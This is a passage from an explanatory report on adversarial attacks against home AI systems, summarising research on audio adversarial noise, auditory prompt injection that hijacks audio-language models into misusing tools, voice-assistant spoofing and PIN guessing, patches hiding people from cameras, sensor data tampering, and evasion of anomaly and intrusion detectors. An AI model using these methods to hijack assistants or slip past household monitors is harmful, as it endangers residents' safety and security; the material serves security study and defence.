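A sound file reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it, but a sound played in a room doesn't. The microphone records something like

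h₀·x(t) + h₁·x(t − 1) + h₂·x(t − 2) + … + noise

where the numbers h₀, h₁ and so on describe the loudspeaker, the echoes from the walls and the microphone.

The movement detector with 400 inputs shows how an echo can weaken an attack. The attack lowered its score by 2.0, from 1.5 to −0.5, because the attacker matched every small change to the sign of its weight. Suppose the positive and negative weights alternate, and an echo adds a copy of the changes at half strength, one place late. Every change in the copy lines up with a weight of the wrong sign, so the echo raises the score by 1.0, to 0.5, and the detector still reports movement. Most speech models first convert sound into frequencies, which makes them less sensitive to such tiny delays, but echoes and missing frequencies still alter the pattern that the attacker computed.

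The usual remedy is to include the room in the calculation. The attacker applies a different random distortion A at every step and minimises the average loss over all of them:

average of L(A(x))

The resulting sound has to work under many conditions, so it depends less on any exact alignment.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, measured how much this helps. They targeted Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model, which takes in sound directly and answers in text. They computed a short burst of noise meant to make the model output its own wake phrase, played it from a laptop, recorded it with an iPhone and gave the recording to the model.

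Noise computed without simulated distortions never worked after playback. Simulating time shifts didn't help, either alone or combined with background noise. Simulating time shifts and missing frequency bands raised the success rate to 70%, and simulating all three distortions raised it to 100%, though that figure comes from ten runs of the model, not ten different rooms. Changing the recorded sound's sample rate by 20% in either direction stopped the attack completely, while the original file still worked after the same change.

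The experiment shows that adversarial noise can still work after being played through the air, but it didn't test a home assistant. The attackers knew all of the model's parameters and used a phone recording in place of a live device. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include a separate wake-word detector or a password for payments.

Playback tests tend to favour the attacker. The recordings for *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) come from a soundproof studio, with the loudspeaker 30 centimetres from the microphone. The researchers wanted to compare equipment without background noise, but an attack would be much harder in a kitchen with a running tap.

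### Hidden instructions for audio-language models

An older assistant turns speech into text and matches the text to a command. An audio-language model can also discuss what it hears, and some can use tools such as email or web search. This gives attackers another route, because a recording that a user asks the model to summarize could contain a disguised instruction to do something else. This is the audio form of prompt injection, which more often uses text.

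In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on 13 open models. The attack makes a model begin its answer with words the attacker chose, such as an offer to search for something. The model then tends to continue as if the user had asked for it.

The attacker doesn't know what the user will say, so the same clip has to work with many different requests. The researchers optimised each clip over 100 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. They also favoured clips that drew the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) away from the user's words. On one model, clips optimised for a single request worked on new requests between 18% and 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal, compared with more than 77% for clips optimised over many requests.

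The attack disguises its changes as a room's natural echo instead of adding hiss. Chen and colleagues base their claim that users won't notice on measurements of sound quality rather than a listening test.

The researchers then sent clips that had worked on the open models to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. All three misused tools in a large share of the trials. One had the same sound-processing part as the model the attackers had used, but a different language model. This is another example of transfer, and it means that publishing an open version of a model can help people attack the commercial one. The researchers sent the clips as files over the internet, so the study doesn't show whether they would still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room with echoes. They also didn't test complete home devices.

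### Sounds that make an assistant miss a command

Making a model transcribe the user's speech incorrectly is an untargeted attack, so it is easier than making the model transcribe one particular sentence. *Adversarial Music* (2019) used music against an assistant's wake-word detector so that the assistant wouldn't activate.

Xie and colleagues built a system that attacks speech while someone is still talking. It listens to the first few seconds, uses a language model to predict the next words, and creates a disturbance for them. It takes about 0.6 seconds to produce three seconds of sound, which is fast enough for live speech. However, they measured the effect by adding the disturbance to recordings, and they assumed no delay in the best case.

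In most homes this would be a nuisance, because the user can repeat the request or press a switch. It could be dangerous for someone who relies on a voice assistant to call for help.

| Test of adversarial audio | Target | How the sound arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2-Audio, an open model | File | Chosen sentence in 100% of runs, for three sentences |
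| Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2-Audio | Played by a laptop, recorded by a phone | Wake phrase in all ten runs |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 13 open models | File | 79% to 96% on average, depending on the type of misbehaviour |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Three commercial voice agents | File sent over the internet | 41% to 65% for misuse of tools |
| Xie and colleagues, 2026 | Wav2Vec 2.0, an open model | File | Word error rate of 35.6%, up from about 2% |

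### From a recognised command to an open door

An assistant that has understood a command may still refuse to carry it out, for example because speaker recognition, which checks whose voice it hears, does not recognise the speaker. When Sugawara and colleagues tested smart speakers in 2019, this feature was off by default and used mainly to personalise answers. With it on, Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchase requests from an unknown voice but still accepted commands to unlock a door.

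Phones were stricter, but they checked the speaker's voice only on the wake word. A different voice could speak the rest of the command, and in 2023 Xia and colleagues still knew of no product that checked the voice there. Imitating the owner's voice for the wake word wasn't difficult. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and found that 35 of 89 others could wake it. Sugawara and colleagues trained four phones and tablets on a woman's voice, and each device accepted at least one of the 18 English voices from an online speech service. Voice cloning has improved since then, so imitation is probably easier now.

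Speaker recognition seems to shorten the range, because it tolerates less distortion. In the NUIT tests, one television could command an Echo Dot from 3.5 metres but had to be within 35 centimetres of an iPhone XR. The pattern isn't consistent, however, since an LG phone that also used speaker recognition on the wake word responded from 4.6 metres.

A spoken PIN protects better if the product limits the number of guesses. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before the user had to open an app. Google Assistant left PINs to lock makers, and the August Smart Lock Pro allowed unlimited guesses. Sugawara and colleagues had a computer speak PINs to a Google Home in a synthetic voice, one after another, until the door unlocked. Trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take 36 hours at 13 seconds per guess. They describe this as a test of the lock's PIN check and don't say that they sent the guesses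 by laser. A limit on attempts would have stopped the attack without any change to the microphone or the speech model.

Someone within earshot can also overhear a PIN, and some commands didn't need one. Assistants often opened linked garage doors without any check, even in systems that required a PIN for the front door.

The assistant's spoken replies can reveal an attack. During the PIN test, anyone at home would soon have noticed the Google Home announcing after each wrong guess that the code was incorrect. An attacker can first tell the device to lower its volume, and some products in the laser study could be silenced entirely. In the NUIT tests, a command from a separate device could silence the reply on 15 of the 17 products. When the command came from the device's own loudspeaker, this worked only on three iPhones, because they control the volume of Siri's voice separately. On the other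 products, turning down the reply would also have turned down the attack.

Some assistants ask for confirmation before acting. In the audio prompt injection study, one model often did this before sending an email, which held the attack's success rate for that task to 59%. Many smart speakers also light up when they receive a command, which Sugawara and colleagues had no way to prevent, but the light only helps if someone is in the room to see it.

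## Can household cameras and activity sensors be fooled?

Researchers have fooled the kinds of models that household cameras and activity sensors use, sometimes with only a printed object in front of a camera. There is much less evidence about finished household products. Activity sensors infer what somebody is doing from radar, radio signals or movement, and the main experiments on them altered the data after the sensor had recorded it. To do that, a stranger outside the house would first have to break into a device or its connection.

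### Why a perturbation can fail through a lens

An attacker who edits an image file can set every pixel exactly, but one who prints the same perturbation can't control exactly what the camera records. The printer gets some colours slightly wrong, daylight or a porch lamp changes them again, and the camera adds blur and noise. If the print turns a little or moves further away, each part of the pattern falls on different pixels from the ones the attacker calculated it for. An echo weakened the attack on the movement detector in a similar way.

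Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, point out that perturbations made by standard methods often stop working after minor changes of this kind. Earlier researchers had fooled a classifier with printed pictures, but they photographed the page almost straight on. The solution that Athalye and colleagues propose, expectation over transformation, includes the distortions in the calculation, much as later researchers did for noise played from a laptop. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

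E_{t∼T}[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E_{t∼T}[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

- **x and x′** are the original picture (or the colouring of a solid object) and the altered version that the attacker will print.
- **T** is the range of distortions the attacker expects, and t is one of them, such as a certain angle, distance and brightness. The classifier therefore receives t(x′), not x′.
- **P(y* | t(x′))** is the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label y* that the attacker wants.
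- **E_{t∼T}** means the average over distortions drawn from T.
- **d** measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same distortion. Athalye and colleagues measured it in a colour space designed to match human perception.
- **λ** sets how much a visible change counts against the attack.

Suppose T contains only two views, from the front and from the side, and two patterns are equally visible. Pattern A produces the wanted label with a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side. For pattern B, the probability is 0.4 from both. Pattern A has the higher average probability, 0.5 compared with 0.4, but its average logarithm is −2.31, lower than B's −0.92. The method chooses B because the logarithm heavily penalises any view from which the attack almost certainly fails.

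There are too many real distortions to average exactly, so the software draws a new sample at each step. For solid objects, each sample contained 40 simulated views. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier, whose parameters they knew, labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and identified it as a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and identified it correctly in ten. It classified ordinary prints of both objects correctly.

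Covering more distortions generally requires a larger perturbation, and the method offers no guarantee for distortions outside T. The simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from these objects, whereas a visitor on a garden path may start ten metres from the doorbell and end up half a metre from it.

### Eyeglass frames and false identities

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed coloured patterns on eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. They chose frames because a bystander wouldn't find them suspicious. They knew the structure and parameters of the network they were attacking. They adapted a network trained on 2,622 celebrities into two versions, one that recognised ten people and one that recognised 143. Both groups included the three researchers who wore the glasses, and both versions correctly identified about 97% of ordinary photographs.

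Each wearer avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonation was less consistent. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time and a woman passed as a man 88% of the time, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time. Three wearers are too few to show how well the method would work for other people. Athalye and colleagues add that the portraits were all taken head-on.

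A stranger at the door gains little from avoiding recognition, since the doorbell has no record of their face. Avoiding recognition could help someone the household has registered, such as a former partner whose arrival should set off an alert. A stranger trying to open a face-recognition lock with a white-box attack like this one would need access to a model already trained to recognize the residents. Holding up a photograph may be easier. Sharif and colleagues note that earlier researchers had impersonated people with pictures from social networks and with 3D-printed masks, though checks for a live face can largely stop both.

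### Patches that hide people

An adversarial patch makes no attempt to be faint. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced a small part of the picture completely and optimised the patch to work in any scene. Their objective is

E_{x, t, l}[ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A takes the patch p, distorts it by t and pastes it into picture x at location l. The average now covers backgrounds and positions as well as distortions, so the attacker doesn't need to know what else the camera will see.

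In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence once a printed sticker was placed beside the banana. A picture of a real toaster worked much less well than the sticker. The researchers think the sticker works because a classifier has to give one label to the whole picture and therefore learns to detect the most prominent object. The sticker also fooled a phone app it wasn't designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the image.

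This patch wouldn't hide a burglar from a detector, which labels each object separately and would probably report both a toaster and a person. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch for that purpose. Their target, YOLOv2, divides a picture into a grid and makes five predictions per cell. Each prediction has an "objectness" score for whether anything is there at all, and a separate score for each kind of object. The attack minimises

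L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

The first term, L_nps, is large if the patch contains colours that a printer can't reproduce. L_tv is large if neighbouring pixels differ sharply, so it favours smooth patterns. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture, and α and β are weights that the researchers set by trial and error. At each step they pasted the patch onto photographs of pedestrians with random size, brightness and contrast, and a random rotation of up to 20 degrees.

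Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own detections without a patch as the correct answers, so it found 100% of the people by definition. A patch of random noise reduced the share to 87.14%, and the best computed patch reduced it to 26.46%. A patch designed to lower only the score for "person" left the share at 77.58%. Patches of this kind tended to make the detector report something else, and one ended up looking like a teddy bear.

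All these percentages come from patches pasted into image files. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed patch about 40 centimetres square and judged that it worked "quite well", but reported no success rate. The patch had to be near the middle of the body, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

A visit also lasts longer than one frame. If the detector had a 26% chance of finding the person in each frame, and the frames were independent, it would find them at least once in ten frames with a probability of 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%. But repetition helps an impersonator. Even with a 16% chance per picture, ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Successive frames look alike, so the real figures could be quite different. Still, requiring several matching frames in a row, rather than just one, would make a lock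 harder to fool but an alert camera easier to evade.

### Newer detectors and cameras on sale

Person detectors have changed since 2019 but remain vulnerable in tests, as the 86.2% average for the AdvTiles camouflage shows. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that success on single frames is weak evidence of success against systems that track people over time or combine ordinary and thermal cameras. Their review also covers clothing that looks harmless until the wearer heats it to switch on the attack. Most home cameras have no thermal sensor, but many switch to near-infrared light after dark, when a pattern that depends on colour may look very different on camera.

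According to Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), earlier attacks on person detection were unstable and hard to reproduce because they ignored how a camera turns a scene into a digital image. Tests outside the laboratory are also uncommon. A table in *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 physical attacks on vision systems, with "real-world data" as the test material for only four. For the others, it lists material such as public image collections and driving simulators. The table is a rough guide, though, since it classes the patch by Thys and colleagues as purely digital despite their filmed test.

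*AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers took apart several popular Wyze home cameras, aiming to attack the AI inside them. Wyze published its firmware online, and the researchers found a person-detection model inside one of a camera's program files. Other files listed the model's labels and the thresholds for reporting a detection, which they expected to help them design adversarial patches. For the newest camera, which had no downloadable firmware yet, they removed the memory chip and read it directly.

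This confirms that somebody who buys a camera can extract its model, but the model was still hard to run. The file was in a proprietary format, and the newer software needed a special chip that the researchers couldn't simulate on a computer. When they ran their own program on the camera, it drew the boxes around people in the wrong places, so they had to look for another method.

The attack used an ordinary software exploit to control the cameras. It put a command in the name of a Wi-Fi network, and the camera ran the command during setup. Wyze had fixed this flaw in one model in January 2024, but a newer model released that March had it too, and Wyze had to fix it again.

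Small on-device models may be easier to fool than large ones. Schulz told SC Media that consumer devices typically lack the computing power for robust AI processing. But no published test seems to have measured how often a patch hides a visitor from a current video doorbell, so the rates for research detectors can't be assumed to apply to doorbells.

There is more direct evidence that a simpler part of these products, the motion sensor, can be fooled. Many battery-powered cameras save energy by recording only after a passive infrared sensor registers a change in heat. it4sec's *Hacking wireless security cameras with a laser* reports that Yan He, Guanchong Huang and Song Fang triggered this sensor by heating a tiny spot with a laser. They produced false motion detections on all 15 wireless cameras they tested, including models from Arlo, Blink and Ring, from up to 120 metres away. This form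 of signal injection creates an event instead of hiding one. A camera that also checks the picture for people might still record a clip of an empty garden without sending a person alert.

### Radar, Wi-Fi and worn sensors

Doppler radar sends out radio waves and measures how movement changes the frequency of the echo. It can pick up breathing, so a sensor in the bedroom can monitor someone without a camera. In *Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition*, Yang, Zhao and Yan (2020) trained a small neural network to distinguish four states from these signals. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD starting from the original input.

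| State | Largest change, as a share of the signal's range | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 2.1% | 97.3% | 39.2% | 11.3% |
| Lying on bed | 0.3% | 93.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Turning on bed | 1.4% | 91.0% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| Walking in room | 3.3% | 87.2% | 43.8% | 31.7% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop in accuracy of as much as 85%, is the fall of about 86 percentage points for "no vital signs". Average accuracy over the four states fell by about 50 points, from 92.2% to 41.9%. The recordings labelled "no vital signs" came from an empty room, so the experiment shows that an attacker could make an empty room look occupied. It did not directly test Yang and colleagues' warning that a monitor could mistake a patient without vital signs for one lying in bed.

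The attacker in this study needs full knowledge of the model and the ability to change the readings, for example by breaking into the Wi-Fi connection. The attack is therefore a form of false data injection that uses gradients to choose the false values. The researchers didn't try to produce the changes by moving objects in the room or sending radio signals at the sensor. They also allowed larger changes to the raw readings for turning and walking than for the other two states, so the attacker would need some idea of what the person was doing.

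Other systems recognise lying, sitting, standing or walking from the way a body disturbs ordinary Wi-Fi signals. They also rely on trained classifiers, so in principle the same calculations should work on their data. But the radar results don't show how well those calculations would work on Wi-Fi, because the signals and models are different.

Wearable devices usually measure movement with an accelerometer. An attacker who doesn't have the target's model must rely on transfer, in which inputs crafted to fool one model also fool another. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, using recordings from phones and body-worn sensors. Each input covered 2.56 seconds. For the neural networks that worked on raw readings, it contained 128 readings on each of three axes, or 384 numbers.

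Attacks designed to cause any wrong label often transferred well between different kinds of model trained on the same recordings. They also transferred between models trained on different people's data, but attacks designed to produce the specific label "sitting" almost never did. Transfer also depended heavily on where the sensor was worn. Adversarial examples made for a wrist sensor fooled a chest sensor's model more than 90% of the time at best, and produced "sitting" up to 80% of the time. Examples made for a chest sensor fooled an ankle sensor's model about 40% of the time at best, and almost never produced "sitting".

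Transferring an attack between separate collections of recordings is the closest match to attacking another manufacturer's product. In one such test, the best attack succeeded 40% of the time when allowed to change each reading by up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 45% of the full range. With a limit of 0.1, no attack succeeded more than 0.2% of the time. With another pair of collections, the success rate reached 82.5% at the larger limit, but random changes that large might also cause many errors.

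Sah and Ghasemzadeh computed all their changes on recorded data. They assume an attacker who can submit inputs to the target model, which a passer-by can't do with somebody else's watch.

Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, tested an attack on a model that recognised 12 activities from devices worn on the chest, wrist and ankle. The attacker had hacked only the ankle device, so they could read and change just nine of the 23 signals. The attacker knew the model, and trained a second network to turn the ankle readings into a perturbation meant to make the model output a chosen label.

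To train that network, the attacker also needs to know roughly what the other two devices normally report. When the researchers trained it on real readings from all three devices, more than half of the attacks succeeded even for the hardest pair of activities. The success rate fell when they used estimates based on data from five other people, and fell further with data from only three. Even then, the attacker could often make raised arms look like walking, but usually couldn't make them look like jogging. The hacked device was on the ankle, the most informative of the three positions, so a hacked wrist device might give the attacker less influence.

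Kurniawan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken in, and did not carry out a break-in themselves. Without a break-in, an attacker would have to move the wearer's ankle by precisely calculated amounts 50 times a second and alter the magnetic field around it.

### A missed intruder, a false identity and a missed fall

Of the three errors, a missed intruder is the easiest to cause physically, because the attacker succeeds if the system outputs any label other than "person", and a patch requires no access to the household's data. The damage depends on whether the household has a backup, such as a door contact or a camera that records continuously.

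Getting a camera to identify an intruder as a resident is harder than causing just any error, because the attacker needs one particular label. But if face recognition controls the lock, one success can let the intruder in, and the log may record that a resident came home. A household that uses face recognition only to announce visitors risks much less.

A missed fall could be the most serious error, since somebody may lie injured for hours, but it is harder to see who would want to cause one. Thys and colleagues cite fall detection for elderly people as an example of where attacks are unlikely. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest a possible motive in holding users hostage by interfering with a service their health depends on.

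An attacker with access to a sensor's data could also block the data, but the monitoring service might notice that the device had gone offline. False readings that show someone lying quietly in bed might not attract attention. Neither the four states in the radar study nor the 12 activities in the three-sensor study include falling, so the studies' success rates don't measure how often an attack could hide a fall.

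## What happens when fooled classifiers control heating, energy and network security?

In published experiments, attackers have more than doubled a simulated household's energy bill, made classifiers mislabel appliances and illnesses, and hidden attack traffic from software meant to detect it. The physical effect depends on the rule or controller that acts on the readings and labels. Nearly all of these attackers could already alter the home's data or had access to its network, so the adversarial step mostly helped them go unnoticed.

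### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

Many automation rules act as soon as a number crosses a threshold. *Activity Recognition Protection for IoT Trigger-Action Platforms* (Aghvamipanah, Amini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that switches off a kitchen cooktop if its voltage rises above 240 volts. The last true reading was 238.25 volts. A false reading of 240.57 volts, about 1% higher, was enough to trigger the switch-off command.

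A heating controller works in a feedback loop, which can limit the damage. If a thermostat reads 1 °C too low, it heats the room to 1 °C above the target and then stops. The error doesn't grow, because the warmer room raises the next reading.

Errors can build up when software adds up readings. Suppose a home battery's controller estimates the stored charge by summing the measured current over time, and an attacker makes the charging current look 0.5 amps higher than it is. The estimate is 5 amp-hours too high after ten hours of charging and 25 amp-hours too high after fifty, a quarter of the capacity of a 100 amp-hour battery. The house may then run out of stored power in the evening, even though no single reading looked odd.

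Xiao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Manipulation*, exploited this kind of delay. They trained software to generate false voltage and current readings close to the real ones, and fed them to a battery controller before a chosen time. At that time, the controller ran the battery the way the attacker wanted. They tested this on a real-time simulator of a small power network, not in a house.

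Some newer energy controllers use a neural network to choose actions directly from the readings, so an adversarial example can change the action itself. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that such attacks could have a significant impact, and that limiting the size of the changes to the readings made the attacks hard to detect.

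### SHATTER: cooling an empty kitchen

The most detailed study of a home controller is by Haque, Ngouen and colleagues (2023), in *SHATTER*. Their simulated house tracks where each resident is and what they are doing, and supplies each room with only as much air as it needs. For cooling, the controller solves

airflow × (target temperature − supply air temperature) × 0.3167 = heat from people + heat from appliances

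with airflow in cubic feet per minute, temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit and heat in watts. (Both sides count as positive amounts here.) If the supply air is 20 °F cooler than the target, a person giving off 100 watts needs about 16 cubic feet per minute. A false report that this person is cooking, with another 1,000 watts of heat, raises that to about 174. A second equation sets the airflow needed to keep carbon dioxide at its target level.

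In the researchers' comparison, this controller cost roughly half as much to run as one that assumes average conditions. It saves money by using detailed information about the residents, and the attacker falsifies that same information.

The attacker must also get past an anomaly detector, which learns how long each resident usually stays in a room after arriving at a certain time. For example, someone who enters the bathroom at 2 pm might normally stay for 20 to 30 minutes. The detector clusters past pairs of arrival time and length of stay, and draws a boundary around each cluster. It raises an alarm when a new pair falls outside every boundary.

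Each boundary is a polygon, so an attacker who knows its corners can write it as a set of inequalities. A solver then looks for the most expensive schedule of false locations that meets these conditions:

- Each resident is in exactly one place at any minute.
- A resident leaves a room before the stay becomes long enough to raise an alarm, and only after a stay that falls inside a boundary.
- The false temperature and carbon dioxide readings agree with the false occupants and the airflow.

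If one resident can be in any of five places each minute, including outdoors, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible schedules for ten minutes. A whole day has far too many to search, so the researchers optimised ten minutes at a time. The kitchen is the most attractive false location for an attacker, because supplying air for someone doing the most demanding task there costs about twenty times as much as in the bedroom.

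The data came from ARAS, a public collection of minute-by-minute records from two real homes with two residents each, covering about a month. The results for House A were:

| Attack on House A | Energy cost for the month |
|---|---|
| None | $244.69 |
| Always choose the most expensive room and stay as long as allowed | $517.51 |
| SHATTER, with tight boundaries in the detector | $549.58 |
| SHATTER, with loose boundaries in the detector | $745.04 |
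| An earlier attack that ignores the learned detector | $775.83 |

The detectors flagged 60% to 100% of the earlier attack's false data. SHATTER's planning added $32.07 to the simple strategy's cost in House A, but in House B the simple strategy was slightly more effective, with a cost of $307.06 compared with $299.69 for SHATTER.

The two detectors also show that results against simple attacks can be misleading. The one with loose boundaries did better on most of the tests with the earlier, cruder attacks, but it left SHATTER more room because it had drawn its boundaries around every training example, including unusual ones. Neither detector was very good, since a month of data is little to learn from. Even with all the training data, the tighter one was right on only 67% to 83% of test cases, so a better-trained detector might limit the damage further.

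In a second version, the attacker also switched on appliances, using false activity to give the controller an apparent reason for them to be on. The attacker chose appliances in rooms where nobody would notice, such as a washing machine while the resident slept behind a closed door. This added $124.93 to the month's cost in House A and $60.03 in House B. When the attacker had access to the sensors in only two of the four rooms, the extra cost fell to $33.74 and $4.91. Limiting the attacker to three of the 13 appliances reduced it much less, to $93.05 and $50.82. Haque and colleagues conclude that protecting the occupancy and air sensors should take priority over protecting the appliances.

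They also built a model house at 1:24 scale, with small fans, and light bulbs representing people and appliances. In a test based on one hour of data, altering messages on the house's network raised energy use by 78%. In one scenario, the controller received data that both residents were cooking, while one was actually showering and the other napping. The kitchen became too cold and the occupied rooms warmed up. Real residents might well notice these temperature changes, even if the anomaly detector missed the attack.

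### Smart meters

A smart meter reports a household's total power use, and a classifier can identify which appliances are running from the pattern. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack for Deep Learning Classifiers in IoT Applications*, Singh and Sikdar attacked such classifiers using UK-DALE, a public dataset from five British households with readings every six seconds. Each of five appliances had a separate model that detected only whether that appliance was in use.

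The attacker couldn't see inside these models, so they computed the changes on substitute models and relied on the same changes fooling the real ones. Without querying the real model, the attacker changed its output for between 21.8% (vacuum cleaner) and 52.5% (hair dryer) of the readings. When the attacker could check the real model's output up to four times and alter the readings further if the output hadn't changed, the success rate rose to between 54.7% (microwave) and 82.1% (hair dryer).

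The substitute and the real model learned from separate parts of the same dataset, so the attacker had very similar data, which an outsider might not have. Singh and Sikdar also compared histograms of the true and altered readings and found them much alike, but readings with similar histograms can still differ in ways a trained detector could learn.

The experiment produced wrong labels but did not test their effects. Singh and Sikdar suggest that mislabelled appliances could disrupt variable pricing or the management of electricity demand, causing losses for the utility. If a household's meter data is used only to produce a monthly chart, mislabelling would just make the chart inaccurate.

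### Health monitors

A wrong label could be much more serious if it changes somebody's treatment. *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (Newaz, Haque and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that combines readings from several devices, classifies the patient's condition and can respond automatically, for example with a new dose of medicine. The paper's main scenario involves a hospital patient, but the devices include a smartwatch and a blood pressure monitor that people also use at home.

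The simulation used 17,000 records from public health databases to model eight devices. The classifiers had to distinguish 11 states, including high blood pressure, sleeping, exercise, stroke and heart attack.

| Attack | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Success in producing a chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Decision tree | 90.16% | 57.89% | 15.68% |
| HopSkipJump | Neural network | 85.14% | 61.00% | 20.43% |
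| Fast gradient method | Logistic regression | 88.11% | 85.09% | 0.26% |
| Gradient estimation from scores | Random forest | 90.21% | 77.92% | 8.22% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the attacks, because the researchers mostly paired each one with a different model. Making a model output a label the attacker had chosen was again hard, and HopSkipJump and the fast gradient method never succeeded when the attacker could change readings only within a 10% limit.

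The records also came from separate databases for different vital signs, including a synthetic one for heart signals, so they may not reproduce how one person's pulse, breathing and blood oxygen change together. A real monitor could use those relationships to spot false readings. The researchers did not simulate a wrong dose either.

### Why network traffic can't be altered like pixels

Some home security products use classifiers to check network traffic for signs that a device is under attack or taking part in an attack. Attackers have less freedom in fooling these classifiers than in fooling a camera. They can change almost any pixel in an image, and the result is still an image. *NetDiffuser* (2026) contrasts such unconstrained inputs with network traffic, which has to follow the network's rules even after an attacker alters it.

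Some values in network traffic have fixed limits. A flag in a packet is either 0 or 1, and the field that limits how many routers a packet may pass through runs from 0 to 255. Other values depend on each other, and *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) checks adversarial examples for both numerical and categorical dependencies. *AdIoTack*, by Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili, gives a numerical example in which an attack algorithm might require at least ten packets totalling no more than 100 bytes. But an Ethernet frame, the unit in which many home networks carry data, must be at least 64 bytes long, so ten take up at least 640 bytes. The classifier might accept the algorithm's numbers as normal, but nobody could send traffic that matches them.

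The altered traffic must also still do harm. If an attacker wants to flood a target with 1,000 packets a minute, cutting that to five would fool the detector but no longer flood the target. The attacker can add harmless-looking packets but can't remove any that a device has already sent. However, an attacker can make larger changes to traffic than to a picture, because people don't look at packets the way they look at pictures.

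### The Cardiff study: disguising a flood of packets

In *Hardening machine learning denial of service (DoS) defences against adversarial attacks* (2021), Anthi, Williams and colleagues tested classifiers that detect denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a device with traffic until it stops responding. At Cardiff University, they used recordings from a test network with cameras, a smart plug, a lamp, an Echo Dot and other household devices. The data included 41,236 attack packets and 110,390 normal ones.

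On unaltered test data, a decision tree caught all 16,495 attack packets and raised one false alarm. The researchers then gave several fields in the attack packets random values from the range common in normal traffic, or switched flags on and off at random, but didn't change the timing. The tree then missed 13,150 of the 16,495 packets, or about 80%. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 99.9% to 52.7%. A Bayesian network, which combines probabilities for the different fields, did best on the altered data, with an F1 score of 89.3%.

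The tree seems to have learned how the attack tools build packets as much as the attack itself. Most normal packets carried a flag that forbids splitting them into smaller pieces, and few attack packets did. When the researchers set only this flag at random, the tree missed 8,250 attack packets, almost exactly half, as one would expect if it let through nearly every packet with the flag on. When they changed only the limit on how many routers a packet may pass through, which the tools set to 64 by default, the tree missed 9,594.

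Anthi and colleagues altered the packets in the dataset but didn't send them to a device. They argue, plausibly, that flood packets can be altered in these ways and the attack will still work, but they didn't test whether the altered packets would still knock a camera offline. Retraining the tree with 1,650 altered packets brought its score back to 99.5%, but the test packets had been altered by the same procedure.

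### AdIoTack: a live test on nine devices

Pashamokhtari and colleagues sent altered traffic across a working network. In the attack they tested live, the attacker sends a household device many connection requests with a forged return address. The device replies to that address and so helps flood someone else with traffic.

The detector was a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote on which type of device produced the last minute of traffic, using 16 counts of packets and bytes. If too few trees agree, the software reports an anomaly. The forest was trained on 668,415 one-minute records of normal traffic and identified devices with 96% accuracy. The paper gives its false-positive rate as 9% in one place and 0.09% in another. With nine devices checked every minute, the first rate would produce about 1,170 false alarms a day and the second about 12.

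Decision trees have no gradient to follow, so the attacker looks for traffic that satisfies the tests in many trees at once. Suppose one tree labels traffic "Chromecast" if it has more than 100 internet packets and more than 50 clock-setting packets. Another does so if it has more than 10 address lookups and at most 60 clock-setting packets. If the attacker adds 55 clock-setting packets and 11 lookups to a flood of 1,000 internet packets, both trees label it "Chromecast". This works because a test for more than 100 packets gives the same result for 101 and 1,000. On average, the attack needed 2% to 14% extra packets, depending on the type of flood.

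In a 35-minute live test on a Belkin switch, a Chromecast and a Netatmo camera, the detector caught the plain floods. It missed the floods with cover traffic in every minute but one, when a network fault dropped some of the added packets. The attack was impossible on three other devices. A Samsung camera was already sending too much traffic to fit any of the attacker's recipes, and a Philips Hue bulb and an Amazon Echo didn't respond the way the attack needed.

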